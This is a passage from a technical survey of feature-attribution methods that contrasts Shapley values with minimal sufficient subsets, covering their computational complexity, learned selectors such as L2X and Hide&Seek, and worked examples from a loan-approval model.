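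With hard 0/1 outputs, the first three definitions agree. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that the gap between the average output and the prediction then equals the probability that the decision changes. If the prediction is 1, outputs can only deviate downwards, so deviations can't cancel. In the OR model at (1, 1), knowing either feature gives an average output of 1 because the output is then certain to be 1. A misleading match like the one for $X_3$ requires outputs on both sides of the prediction.

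For regression there is no decision to preserve. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021), which predates their criticism of averaging, instead uses the probability that the squared deviation from the prediction is at most some tolerance $t$. If outputs within 0.1 of the prediction count as the same, $t$ is 0.01. The probability is then about 0.09 when only $X_3$ is known, barely above the 0.085 when nothing is known. Knowing $X_1$ and $X_2$ raises it to 0.54, and adding $X_6$ makes it 1. The case against choosing $X_3$ is much clearer with this measure than with the probability of approval.

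Like a Shapley value, a same decision probability depends on how one hides features. The earlier example model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two features agree in 90% of cases. At (1, 1), if only $x_2$ is known, the output stays the same with probability 0.9 under conditional hiding and 0.5 under marginal hiding. Wang and colleagues use conditional hiding, as do Amoukou and Brunel, so with a required probability of 0.9, their definitions would accept the unused $x_2$ as a complete explanation.

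### A prediction that cannot change

The fourth definition does not involve probability. Papers that use it call a subset that meets it a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. If the subset contains no unnecessary features, they may also call it a prime implicant, a term from logic. For the exact output of 0.3, the only prime implicant is the set met earlier, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$.

This looks like the right answer here, but the definition is very demanding when the output must stay exactly the same. In a linear model with twenty nonzero coefficients, changing any feature changes the output, so the only sufficient subset is all twenty features. The definition is more useful for decisions, where several outputs count as the same. Even there, Wang and colleagues note that certainty often requires many features, which makes the explanation complicated. In *On Computing Probabilistic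 Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) object for the same reason to covering every possible completion of the instance, and allow a small fraction of exceptions instead.

Requiring certainty about the decision can also let the inactive part of the model into the explanation. If we know $X_1$ to $X_4$ but not $X_6$, the output is either 0.3 or 0.6. Both are positive, so the lender approves either way. We can't drop any of the four features without losing this guarantee. $X_3$ and $X_4$ therefore belong to a valid explanation of the approval, namely that the person would qualify under either formula.

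That is a reasonable thing to tell an applicant. It is still a different statement from "these are the features that the model used".

### Minimal and minimum-size subsets

The two explanations of the approval differ in an important way. Let a subset be sufficient if it meets the chosen standard, whether that is certainty or a probability of at least $\delta$. Then:

- A sufficient subset is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient.
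- A sufficient subset has minimum size if no other sufficient subset has fewer features.

Every minimum-size subset is minimal, but some minimal subsets are larger. For the approval, $\{X_1, X_2, X_6\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4\}$ are both minimal, but only the first has minimum size. A search that starts with all six features and drops $X_6$ early will end with the larger one, so a method guaranteed to find a minimal subset may not find the smallest.

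Terminology varies between papers. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call the two kinds subset-minimal and cardinally minimal. Amoukou and Brunel use "Minimal Sufficient Explanation" for a subset of minimum size.

When a subset must guarantee the output to count as sufficient, one can find a minimal subset by removing features one at a time for as long as the rest remain sufficient. This works because adding features to a sufficient subset always leaves it sufficient. When the required probability is below 1, this method can fail, as an example from Arenas and colleagues shows. The model has three binary features and outputs 0 if exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 1.

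| Number of features known | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 |

Suppose we require a probability of 5/8. A search that starts from all three features and removes one at a time returns all three, because removing any one lowers the probability to 1/2. But the empty set is also sufficient. To be sure that a subset is minimal, we have to check much smaller subsets as well as those with one feature fewer.

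### What the penalty and the threshold decide

All these definitions except certainty need a number from the user, and the number can determine the answer. For the approval in the two-part model, the smallest sufficient subsets are:

| Required probability | Smallest sufficient subsets |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The empty set |
| 0.6 | $\{X_3\}$ |
| 0.75 | $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_3, X_4\}$ |
| 0.9 | $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2, X_6\}$ |
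| Above 0.9 | $\{X_1, X_2, X_6\}$ |

At 0.6, the unique best explanation is the feature that the model ignored. It wins because $X_6$ is hidden, which is also why it gets credit in a Shapley explanation. The value 0.6 is also further from the threshold than 0.2 or 0.1, so it protects the decision better in the half of cases where it counts.

This weakens the suggestion that just looking at the best submodel could avoid the problems of averaging. The Shapley scores at this instance are 0.15 for both $X_1$ and $X_3$. A best submodel chosen by a strict standard leaves out $X_3$, while one chosen by a lenient standard can contain only $X_3$, which is worse than the Shapley explanation.

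Suppose we minimise the expected squared deviation plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each feature. This objective equals 0.757 for the empty set and $3\lambda$ for $\{X_1, X_2, X_6\}$, so we select the three features if $\lambda$ is below about 0.252 and the empty set if it is above. No penalty selects a subset of one or two features, because the first two features reduce the deviation by only about 0.21 each, while the third removes the remaining 0.34.

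Limiting the subset's size gives different results. The best single feature is $X_1$, and the best pair is $X_1$ and $X_6$, although the pair's expected squared deviation is still 0.343. Reporting the deviation along with the subset would at least show how incomplete the explanation is.

### How hard it is to find the smallest subset

With six features there are only 64 subsets, so we can check them all. For larger models, it matters whether a faster method exists. Computer scientists call a problem polynomial if some algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. Counting problems that are #P-hard, such as counting the inputs for which a logical formula is true, are at least as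 difficult.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the smallest subset of features that makes a decision certain, for models with binary inputs and outputs. For linear classifiers, this subset can be found in polynomial time. Fixing a feature improves the worst-case score by the difference between the feature's actual contribution and its worst possible one, so one can add the features with the largest differences until the decision is certain.

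For decision trees, finding the smallest subset is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but its solutions are quick to check. For neural networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, Barceló and colleagues prove that the same problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP. Even checking one proposed subset is hard for these networks, because it requires ruling out every combination of hidden values that would change the decision. The problem gets easier if each hidden feature takes a single fixed reference value, but *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that it is still NP-complete.

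Allowing exceptions makes the explanations shorter but the search harder. Wäldchen and colleagues consider Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent, and require the decision to be preserved with a probability of at least 1/2 but less than 1. The problem is then $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete, since it involves both searching over subsets and counting the hidden values that preserve the decision.

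Settling for a nearly smallest subset doesn't help in the worst case. With $d$ features, returning all of them gives a subset at most $d$ times as large as the smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any $\alpha > 0$. This holds even if the algorithm may estimate the probabilities roughly, for example by sampling.

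Arenas and colleagues show that finding a minimum-size subset is also hard for decision trees, for every fixed probability. They also show that finding a merely minimal subset is easy when the required probability is 1, but hard when the user can choose the probability. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the minimum size is hard. There are exceptions for trees with special structure, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) relaxes the definition so that minimal subsets can be found in polynomial time for decision trees.

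The newest results, from Bassan and colleagues, differ between one prediction and a whole dataset. For neural networks and tree ensembles with a finite set of reference cases, even a minimal subset for one prediction is hard to find. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within any bounded factor of the minimum size, even with only one reference case.

But if one averages the same decision probability over all cases, one can find a minimal subset in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. This is because additional information never lowers the average. In the two-part model, learning $X_6$ after $X_3$ lowers the probability of approval from 0.65 to 0.5 for our applicant, but raises it to 0.8 for someone with the same $x_3$ and a positive $x_6$. Over the whole population, the gains are at least as large as the losses, so removing features one at a time again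 finds a minimal subset.

### How hard it is to compute exact Shapley values

The Shapley formula also runs over exponentially many subsets, but its weights depend only on their sizes. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, use this to prove that, with independent features, computing exact SHAP scores is no harder than computing the model's average output. Knowing the sum of $v(S)$ over all subsets of each size is enough. One can find these sums by computing the average output under several altered distributions, each making the instance's own values more likely by a different amount, and then solving a system of linear equations.

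Exact scores can therefore be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. Computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions), because even the average output of these models is hard to compute.

The ranking of models thus partly reverses:

| Model | Smallest subset that makes the decision certain | Exact Shapley values |
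|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Additive classifier | Polynomial | Hard |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete (ReLU) | #P-hard (sigmoid) |

The row for additive classifiers comes from *Additive Models Explained* (2025), which covers models with discrete, listable inputs and models made of smooth curves. For additive models that predict quantities instead of classes, Shapley values can also be computed in polynomial time.

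The table assumes convenient ways of hiding features. With conditional hiding and correlated features, Van den Broeck and colleagues found that exact scores can be hard to compute even for a model that simply returns one of its inputs. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that marginal hiding avoids this problem for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. For ensembles that take a majority vote, exact scores are hard to compute under marginal hiding too. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues find that they are hard to compute even with a single fixed reference point.

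These are all worst-case results, so they don't show that a typical explanation is infeasible to compute. Arenas and colleagues used SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, to find small subsets for practical decision trees. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for a related class of optimisation problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

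The two kinds of explanation still differ in practice. A Shapley value is an average, so one can estimate it from a random sample of subsets, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. But such a sample may never include the smallest sufficient subset, and finding a fairly small sufficient subset doesn't show whether a much smaller one exists.

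## Finding a small subset that explains the prediction

Most practical methods find a small subset without proving that no smaller one exists. Like SHAP, they start by hiding features and recording how the model's output changes, but they summarise the results differently.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to hide features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. SHAP summarises them with Shapley values. Other methods return what Covert and colleagues call a high-value subset. If $u(S)$ is the value of subset $S$, these methods search for one of the three kinds of subset described earlier: the smallest $S$ with $u(S)$ at or above a threshold, the $S$ of size $k$ with the highest $u(S)$, or the $S$ with the highest $u(S) -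 \lambda|S|$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty per feature.

Both kinds of summary can use the same measurements. For the two-part model at the instance with $x_3 = 0.6$ and a prediction of 0.3, we define $u(S)$ as the negative of the expected squared deviation from 0.3.

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | $X_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of $u$ | 0.293 | 0.271 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.026 |
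| In the best subset of three | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Choosing the three features with the highest Shapley values, $X_1$, $X_2$ and either $X_3$ or $X_4$, leaves an expected squared deviation of 0.212, while the best subset leaves none. Learning $X_6$ reduces the deviation by 0.38 if we know only $X_1$ and $X_2$, but increases it by 0.33 if we know only $X_3$ and $X_4$, so its contributions largely cancel. Averaging can therefore hide how a feature performs in the best submodel for a single prediction, too.

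### Training a network to choose the features

Searching for a subset separately for every instance is slow. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a network to choose the features instead. Their method, L2X, works like this:

1. The user sets the number of features, $k$.
2. A selector network reads the whole instance and gives each feature a weight.
3. Up to $k$ features are kept by random draws that favour large weights. During training the draws are slightly blurred, because the selector can't learn from an all-or-nothing choice by ordinary gradient methods.
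4. A second network, the predictor, receives the chosen features, with zeros in place of the rest, and tries to reproduce the model's output.
5. Training adjusts both networks together to make the predictor more accurate.

Explaining a new prediction takes one run of the selector, which gives the $k$ features with the largest weights, whereas LIME and SHAP need thousands of model runs per instance.

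Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model's prediction from only the ten words L2X selected matched its original prediction for over 90% of reviews. People who saw only those words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time, about as often as people who read the full reviews (83.3%).

INVASE, another method from 2018, gives each feature its own probability of being selected and penalises the number of features selected, so the size of the subset can vary between instances.

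Even a perfectly trained selector of this kind can choose the wrong features. It is trained to pick a subset for which the average output matches the model's output, and we saw earlier that such a match can be a coincidence. Suppose we turn the two-part model, with output $f$, into a classifier whose probability of approval is $0.5 + f/4$. Our applicant then has a probability of 0.575. The average probability given only $X_3$ is also 0.575, so the ideal selector with $k = 1$ picks $X_3$, which the model doesn't use here. The match doesn't even have to be exact, since the selector would still pick $X_3$ over $X_1$ for almost any $x_3$ between 0.2 and 1.

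Penalizing size doesn't make the ideal selector pick $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$, because $X_3$ alone already scores perfectly. The selector picks $X_3$ if the penalty is below about 0.011 per feature and nothing if it is higher.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

Training the selector and predictor together causes a different problem. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel per image, with 96% accuracy. No single pixel contains that much information. The selector had seen the whole image, so it could work out the digit and pick a pixel whose position encoded it.

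To detect such leakage, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel is hidden at random with probability 1/2. EVAL-X isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the code. They also propose a selector, REAL-X, which they train with such a predictor from the start.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
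| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. The test put L2X at a disadvantage because Jethani and colleagues used the smallest selection that kept each method's accuracy within 5% of the full model's. But without EVAL-X, the one-pixel explanations would have looked like the best.

For 50 chest X-rays, two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three selectors' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This is evidence that REAL-X's selections are useful to a doctor, but not that they show what the classifier relied on.

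Leakage particularly affects switching features. In the two-part model, a selector can show the predictor $X_1$ and $X_2$ when the first part applies and $X_3$ and $X_4$ when the second does. This choice of features reveals which formula to use, so the selector can leave out $X_6$ and select one feature fewer. The explanation then omits the feature that determined which formula applied.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) identifies another code. If the predictor always receives zero for a hidden feature, it can learn that a zero in the switching feature means the true value is positive. The selector then needs to reveal that feature only when its value is negative. In the paper's tests, INVASE selected the switching feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, although it mattered in all of them.

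Their own method, Hide&Seek, replaces hidden values with random draws from the feature's distribution, which makes it much harder for the predictor to tell what is hidden. It also replaces a proportion of each feature instead of all or nothing:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j$$

In this formula, $x_j$ is the real value, $\hat{x}_j$ is the random draw, and $m_j$, between 0 and 1, is how much of the real value remains. The selector outputs the $m_j$, and a feature counts as selected if its $m_j$ is above 0.5. Gradients can pass through the formula, so the two networks can train together without the blurred draws of L2X. A penalty on the $m_j$ starts near zero and grows during training, so the networks first learn to predict well and then to use fewer features.

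Hide&Seek and REAL-X both found the switching feature in 100% of cases in the median run. Leakage is strictly impossible only if the $m_j$ are all 0 or 1 and the draws take the visible features into account, which Hide&Seek doesn't do. But it still found the switching feature more than 99.4% of the time when the correlation between features was as high as 0.9.

### Do learned selectors find the right features more often?

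Ellinson and colleagues also compared the selectors with SHAP and LIME on simulated data with eleven features. SHAP, LIME and L2X have to be told how many features to return. In two of the six datasets that number was sometimes too high, which made false selections unavoidable. The other four allow a fair comparison, and the table gives the share of the relevant features that each method found, as the median of 20 runs:

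| Method | Product of two features | Sum of four squares | Four nonlinear terms | Switch between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| INVASE | 100% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| SHAP | 64% | 95% | 92% | 72% |
| LIME | 19% | 100% | 96% | 51% |
| L2X | 30% | 75% | 43% | 53% |

Hide&Seek, REAL-X and INVASE choose their own number of features, but at most 9% of their selections on these datasets were wrong. Training also never uses the list of relevant features, so the measure is independent of what the selectors optimise.

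The errors behind SHAP's 64% in the first column must come from the trained model that SHAP explained or from the way the scores were estimated, not from averaging over subsets. For the true formula, the irrelevant features have Shapley values of exactly zero and the two relevant ones share the whole gap equally, so exact scores would identify both relevant features in practically every case. Only the last column tests the criticism of averaging, because there unused features can get credit through the switch.

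The selectors do worse on realistic inputs. Ellinson and colleagues took the correlated features of 30,000 credit card holders and generated outcomes from them with the same formulas. On the three versions with a switch, 28% to 39% of Hide&Seek's selections were wrong. On the sum of squares, Hide&Seek found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found them all.

### Rules with a precision guarantee

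A selector gives no guarantee for the individual case. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, returns a rule such as "if $X_1 > 0$ and $X_6 \le 0$, the model approves", together with an estimate of how often it holds. It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time. For each candidate rule, it draws random variants of the instance that satisfy the conditions and estimates the rule's precision, which is the share of variants for which the model's decision stays the same. The search uses most of its draws on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, keeps several good rules at each step, and favors rules that apply to many cases.

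Precision is an average over everyone the rule covers, so it can be too high for the person who asked. In the two-part model, the rule above has a precision of 0.75. But our applicant has $x_1 = 0.2$, and the probability of approval given only $X_1$ and $X_6$ is 0.6. The rule's precision is higher because it also covers people with larger values of $X_1$.

Amoukou and Brunel require the decision to be stable at every point the rule covers. Their method, which also works for regression, has five steps:

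1. Train a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on the data or on the predictions of the model to be explained.
2. To hide features, ignore the splits that use them. A case that reaches such a split goes down both branches.
3. Collect the training cases that end up in the same leaves as the instance, and measure how many have an outcome close enough to the prediction. This estimates the same decision probability.
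4. Do this for the subsets of the ten features that the forest splits on most often, at most 1,024 in all, and keep the smallest one that reaches the required probability, usually 0.9.
5. Turn the subset into a rule by widening the range of each value for as long as the probability stays high enough.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that, under certain conditions on the forest, the estimate approaches the true probability as the amount of data grows. The search can still miss a feature that isn't among the ten. If the forest approximates the original model badly, the explanation will be wrong about that model.

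They tested the method on a version of the two-part model with 95 irrelevant features added, where three features matter for each case. They also applied SHAP and LIME to the same forest and took the three highest-ranked features from each.

| Method | Relevant features found | Selections that were wrong | Mean squared error of the subset's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset | 99% | 2% | 0.02 |
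| SHAP | 73% | 27% | 0.79 |
| LIME | 50% | 49% | 5.01 |
| INVASE | 99% | 87% | 0.006 |

The last column compares the prediction from the subset with the prediction from all features. The method optimises something close to this, so the first two columns are better evidence. INVASE has the lowest error only because it selected about 23 features per case.

On three real classification datasets, Amoukou and Brunel's rules covered more unseen cases than those of Anchors and were at least as accurate. The methods differed most in stability. When Amoukou and Brunel added slight noise to an instance 50 times, Anchors produced between 7 and 14 different rules on average, compared with one or two for their method. On the Compas recidivism data, Anchors gave an average of seven different rules even without noise because it samples at random, so someone who asked twice for the reasons behind a decision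 could get two different answers.

### Proving that a subset is sufficient

More recent work uses proofs instead of estimated probabilities. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) both use the earlier procedure of dropping features one at a time to reach a minimal sufficient subset. At each step, a verifier (a program that proves statements about a network's outputs) checks whether any change to the dropped features could change the decision.

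To make this feasible, the dropped features may change only within a set distance of their original values. The explanation depends heavily on this distance. If each feature of our applicant may change by at most 0.1, the output can't fall below 0.1, so approval is certain and the empty set is sufficient. If each may change by up to 0.2, fixing either $X_1$ or $X_2$ is enough. With a limit of at most 0.5, $X_6$ can't become positive, so no minimal subset contains $X_3$, $X_4$ or $X_6$.

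This removes the false credit for $X_3$ in the same way as comparing the applicant only with similar cases, and it also hides the role of the switch. Such a guarantee covers only small changes to this applicant's data, so it is much weaker than a claim that the other features don't matter.

### Searching the subsets directly

One can also try many subsets on the model itself, without a selector, forest or verifier. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) does this for text classifiers. Its parallel local search starts from ten random subsets of the required size. At each step it tries a similar subset that it hasn't tried before, and switches to it if the score improves. It stops after about 1,000 runs of the model.

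The score is the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer when only the selected words remain visible. Lower is better, and a negative score means that the model is *more* confident with the subset than with the whole text. Hase and colleagues averaged the scores over subsets with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for classifiers trained to handle hidden words:

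| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 27.1 | 31.0 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −1.6 | 6.1 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −14.9 | 3.0 | −12.7 | −20.3 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.4 | 6.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −5.9 | 3.3 | −6.0 | −9.8 |

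Local search does best on every dataset, but it directly optimises the score in the table, while LIME fits a linear model without using that score. Even random search, which tries random subsets and keeps the best, beats LIME on four of the five datasets. The gap between local search and LIME therefore mostly shows the benefit of optimising the evaluation measure. Local search's advantage over random search, between 1 and 8 points, is a better guide to how well it works. The main comparison doesn't include SHAP.

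Hase and colleagues also used the reverse test, which removes the selected words and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Local search did best in nine of ten comparisons, but again it had searched for subsets that do well on that test.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A text with 90% of its words hidden is unlike anything in an ordinary classifier's training data. Hase and colleagues argue that the classifier's output on such a text depends partly on accidents, such as its random initial weights, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Their example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Hiding the word leaves only a mask symbol, which never appeared in training, so the data don't determine the model's output.

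SHAP also has this problem when it combines feature values that don't belong together. But searching for a subset can make it worse, because the search looks for extreme outputs and may find subsets that score well by accident.

Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training example with most of its words hidden. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with hidden words. On SNLI, the subsets from local search scored −1.7 with an ordinary classifier, which appeared to keep all of its confidence, but 14.2 with classifiers trained with hidden words. Much of the apparent success on the ordinary classifier may therefore have come from its odd behaviour on incomplete sentences.

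The remedy works only for someone who can retrain the model. A bank that has to explain a decision from last year can't replace the model that made it. EVAL-X leaves the original model unchanged, but Hase and colleagues object that its separate model may not show what the original one relied on.

Another option is to build the selection into the model. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) does this for images, with a selector that picks groups of pixels and a classifier that receives only those. The classifier's prediction therefore can't depend directly on the rest of the image. However, the selector still processes the whole image, so its choice of pixels can leak the answer to the classifier unless the training prevents it.

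### Leaving out the evidence against

Another problem is that a subset can raise a classifier's confidence by leaving out words that count against the answer. The negative scores in the table above point to this. In Evidence Inference, the selected words made the classifiers 20 points more confident than the full text did.

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) illustrates the danger with a hospital note. A patient might have a 55% chance of readmission, but if the explanation drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance could appear to be 80%. The paper shows that the features SHAP and LIME rank highest can mislead in the same way, because both methods score features for or against one class.

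They recommend methods that keep the probabilities of all classes close to those of the full model, so that overconfidence also counts as an error. REAL-X does this, but it picked $X_3$ by coincidence because it compares only average probabilities. The expected squared deviation avoids both problems because it penalises outputs that are too high and doesn't let them cancel against outputs that are too low.

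### Sizes and signs

Covert and colleagues call a selected subset a coarse attribution, in which each feature is either important or not. The subset $\{X_1, X_2, X_6\}$ doesn't show that $x_1$ adds twice as much as $x_2$, or whether any of the three features raised the output. A full list of Shapley scores would at least show that "denies" in the hospital note was evidence against readmission.

Rules recover some of this information. For one case in Amoukou and Brunel's simulation, the subset consisted of $X_3$, $X_4$ and the switching feature, which had a value of 0.68. The rule allowed any positive value for the switching feature but only narrow ranges for the other two, such as −3.67 to −3.58 for $X_3$. The exact values of $X_3$ and $X_4$ therefore matter, but only the sign of the switching feature does.

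We can also compute Shapley values within the subset. If we keep $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ hidden and average only over the subsets of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$, then $X_1$ scores 0.15, and $X_2$ and $X_6$ each score 0.075. These scores add up to the full gap of 0.3 because the subset is sufficient, and $X_3$ gets no credit because it stays hidden. The score of $X_6$ is positive here but −0.075 in the full calculation for this instance. This approach retains signed numerical scores, but it still averages over contexts in which $X_6$ is unknown, and the scores depend on which sufficient subset we choose.

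## When several submodels are equally good

There is often no single best subset. If we require our applicant's approval to stay the same with a probability of 0.75, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_3, X_4\}$ tie as the smallest sufficient subsets, although they have no feature in common. Vidal and Ferry note that whole models with nearly identical accuracy also often rely on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

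Ties like these are the strongest argument for averaging. If several subsets do equally well, averaging gives some credit to the features in each, while selecting one subset leaves the others out for no good reason.

### Two games with the same scores

As we saw, two exact copies of a feature get the same scores as two features that only work together. Two small games show what averaging and selection each lose in these cases. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the values of the features in $S$ guarantee the model's decision, and 0 otherwise.

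In the duplicate game, two features always have the same value, so knowing either one is enough to determine the output. In the exclusive-or game, the model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. At the instance (1, 0), both values are needed to determine the output.

| | Duplicates | Exclusive-or pair |
|---|---|---|
| What a feature adds if it comes first | 1 | 0 |
| What a feature adds if it comes last | 0 | 1 |
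| Shapley value of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Smallest sufficient subset | {1} or {2} | {1, 2} |

Selection gives the right answer for the exclusive-or pair, unless the search adds features one at a time. Neither feature improves the model by itself, so such a search may stop at the empty set. Selection keeps one of a set of duplicate features, and the choice may depend only on the order of the columns in the data.

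This can matter to the person who gets the explanation. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a default in either of two credit records, and an applicant has one in both. This is the duplicate game, since either record guarantees the rejection. An explanation that names only the first record is correct, but an applicant who clears only that record will be rejected again. Scores of 1/2 each at least point to both records.

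Now suppose the lender rejects only people with defaults in both records. The scores are still 1/2 and 1/2, but clearing either record is enough to avoid rejection. The average shows which records matter, but not whether the applicant needs to fix one or both.

Methods other than averaging over subsets also have this problem. The two features in each game are interchangeable, so any method that treats them alike and makes the scores add up to 1 must give each feature 1/2. Selection can distinguish the games because it doesn't treat the features alike, and last contributions can because they don't have a fixed total.

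The coincidence also occurs with more than two features. For any model, we could ask which known values guarantee the decision, or which features could reverse it if their values changed. The value function for the second question is $v^*(S) = v(D) - v(D \setminus S)$. A feature's contribution to $v^*$ in any order equals its contribution to $v$ in the reverse order. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so it gives the same scores for both questions.

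Averaging also makes the scores depend on how many copies of a feature there are. Kumar and colleagues show that under conditional hiding, adding an exact copy of one feature changes the scores of the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose we add a copy of feature 2 to the exclusive-or game. Feature 1 now contributes 1 unless it comes first, so its score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while feature 2 and its copy get 1/6 each. With nine identical versions of feature 2, feature 1 would score 0.9.

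Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect fairness audits. If feature 2 is a sensitive attribute and the copy is a harmless-looking stand-in for it, an audit that includes both gives the sensitive attribute a third of the score it would get without the copy.

### The debate about correlated regressors

Statisticians faced a milder version of the duplicate game in regression, where regressors are often highly correlated but not identical. Kruskal's remedy was to average over all orders when no order was known to be relevant.

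Grömping gives a causal argument for crediting a regressor, $X_1$, whose coefficient is zero, and that argument is also a reason to hedge in this way. $X_1$ might cause the other two regressors, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and affect the outcome through them. Or $X_2$ might cause $X_1$ and $X_3$, and $X_1$ might have no effect. Both causal structures lead to the same regression equation, but $X_1$ deserves a share of the explained variance only in the first.

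For two regressors with variance 1, coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and correlation $\rho$, the average over both orders gives $X_1$ the share

$$\beta_1^2 + \beta_1\beta_2\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_2^2 - \beta_1^2)\rho^2$$

The last term, which grows with the correlation, moves credit from the regressor with the larger coefficient to the other one. Grömping regards this as a precaution against uncertainty about the model. When the correlation reaches 1, the shares are equal, as in the duplicate game.

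Critics of the average argue that a regressor with a coefficient of zero should get a share of zero. In 2005, Barry Feldman designed an alternative, called PMVD, that meets this requirement. It also averages over orders of the regressors, but its weights depend on the data, and it gives no weight to orders in which a regressor with a zero coefficient comes before one with a nonzero coefficient.

We can compare the two methods on a pair of models that are almost equally good. Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.99, and one model has the coefficients 0 and 1 while the other has 0.6 and 0.4. The difference between their predictions has a standard deviation of only 0.085, compared with about 1 for the predictions themselves. If the outcome also contains noise with variance 1, a sample of 100 cases gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.7, so we can't tell from the data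 which model is right.

| | Coefficients 0 and 1 | Coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of $X_1$, average over orders | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Share of $X_1$, PMVD | 0 | 0.69 |
| Regressor to keep if we can have only one | $X_2$ | $X_1$ |

The average hardly changes, while the results of PMVD and selection reverse. In Grömping's simulations with four regressors, PMVD was also clearly more variable than the plain average when the regressors were positively correlated, and had at most a slight advantage when the correlations were moderately negative. Grömping calls the shares that result from selecting a single order "quite arbitrary".

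This is a good argument for averaging when we want to know how the outcome depends on the features. It is weaker when we want to explain one trained model, because we know that model's coefficients exactly and have no uncertainty to guard against. If the coefficients are 0 and 1, the model doesn't use $X_1$.

Statisticians never fully accepted the average either. Some think an importance score should reflect both what a regressor explains alone and what it adds to all the others, as the average does. But Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, concluded that no importance measure has a convincing theoretical basis, but that some are useful for a crude assessment when the subject lacks a good theory.

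### Leaving features out instead

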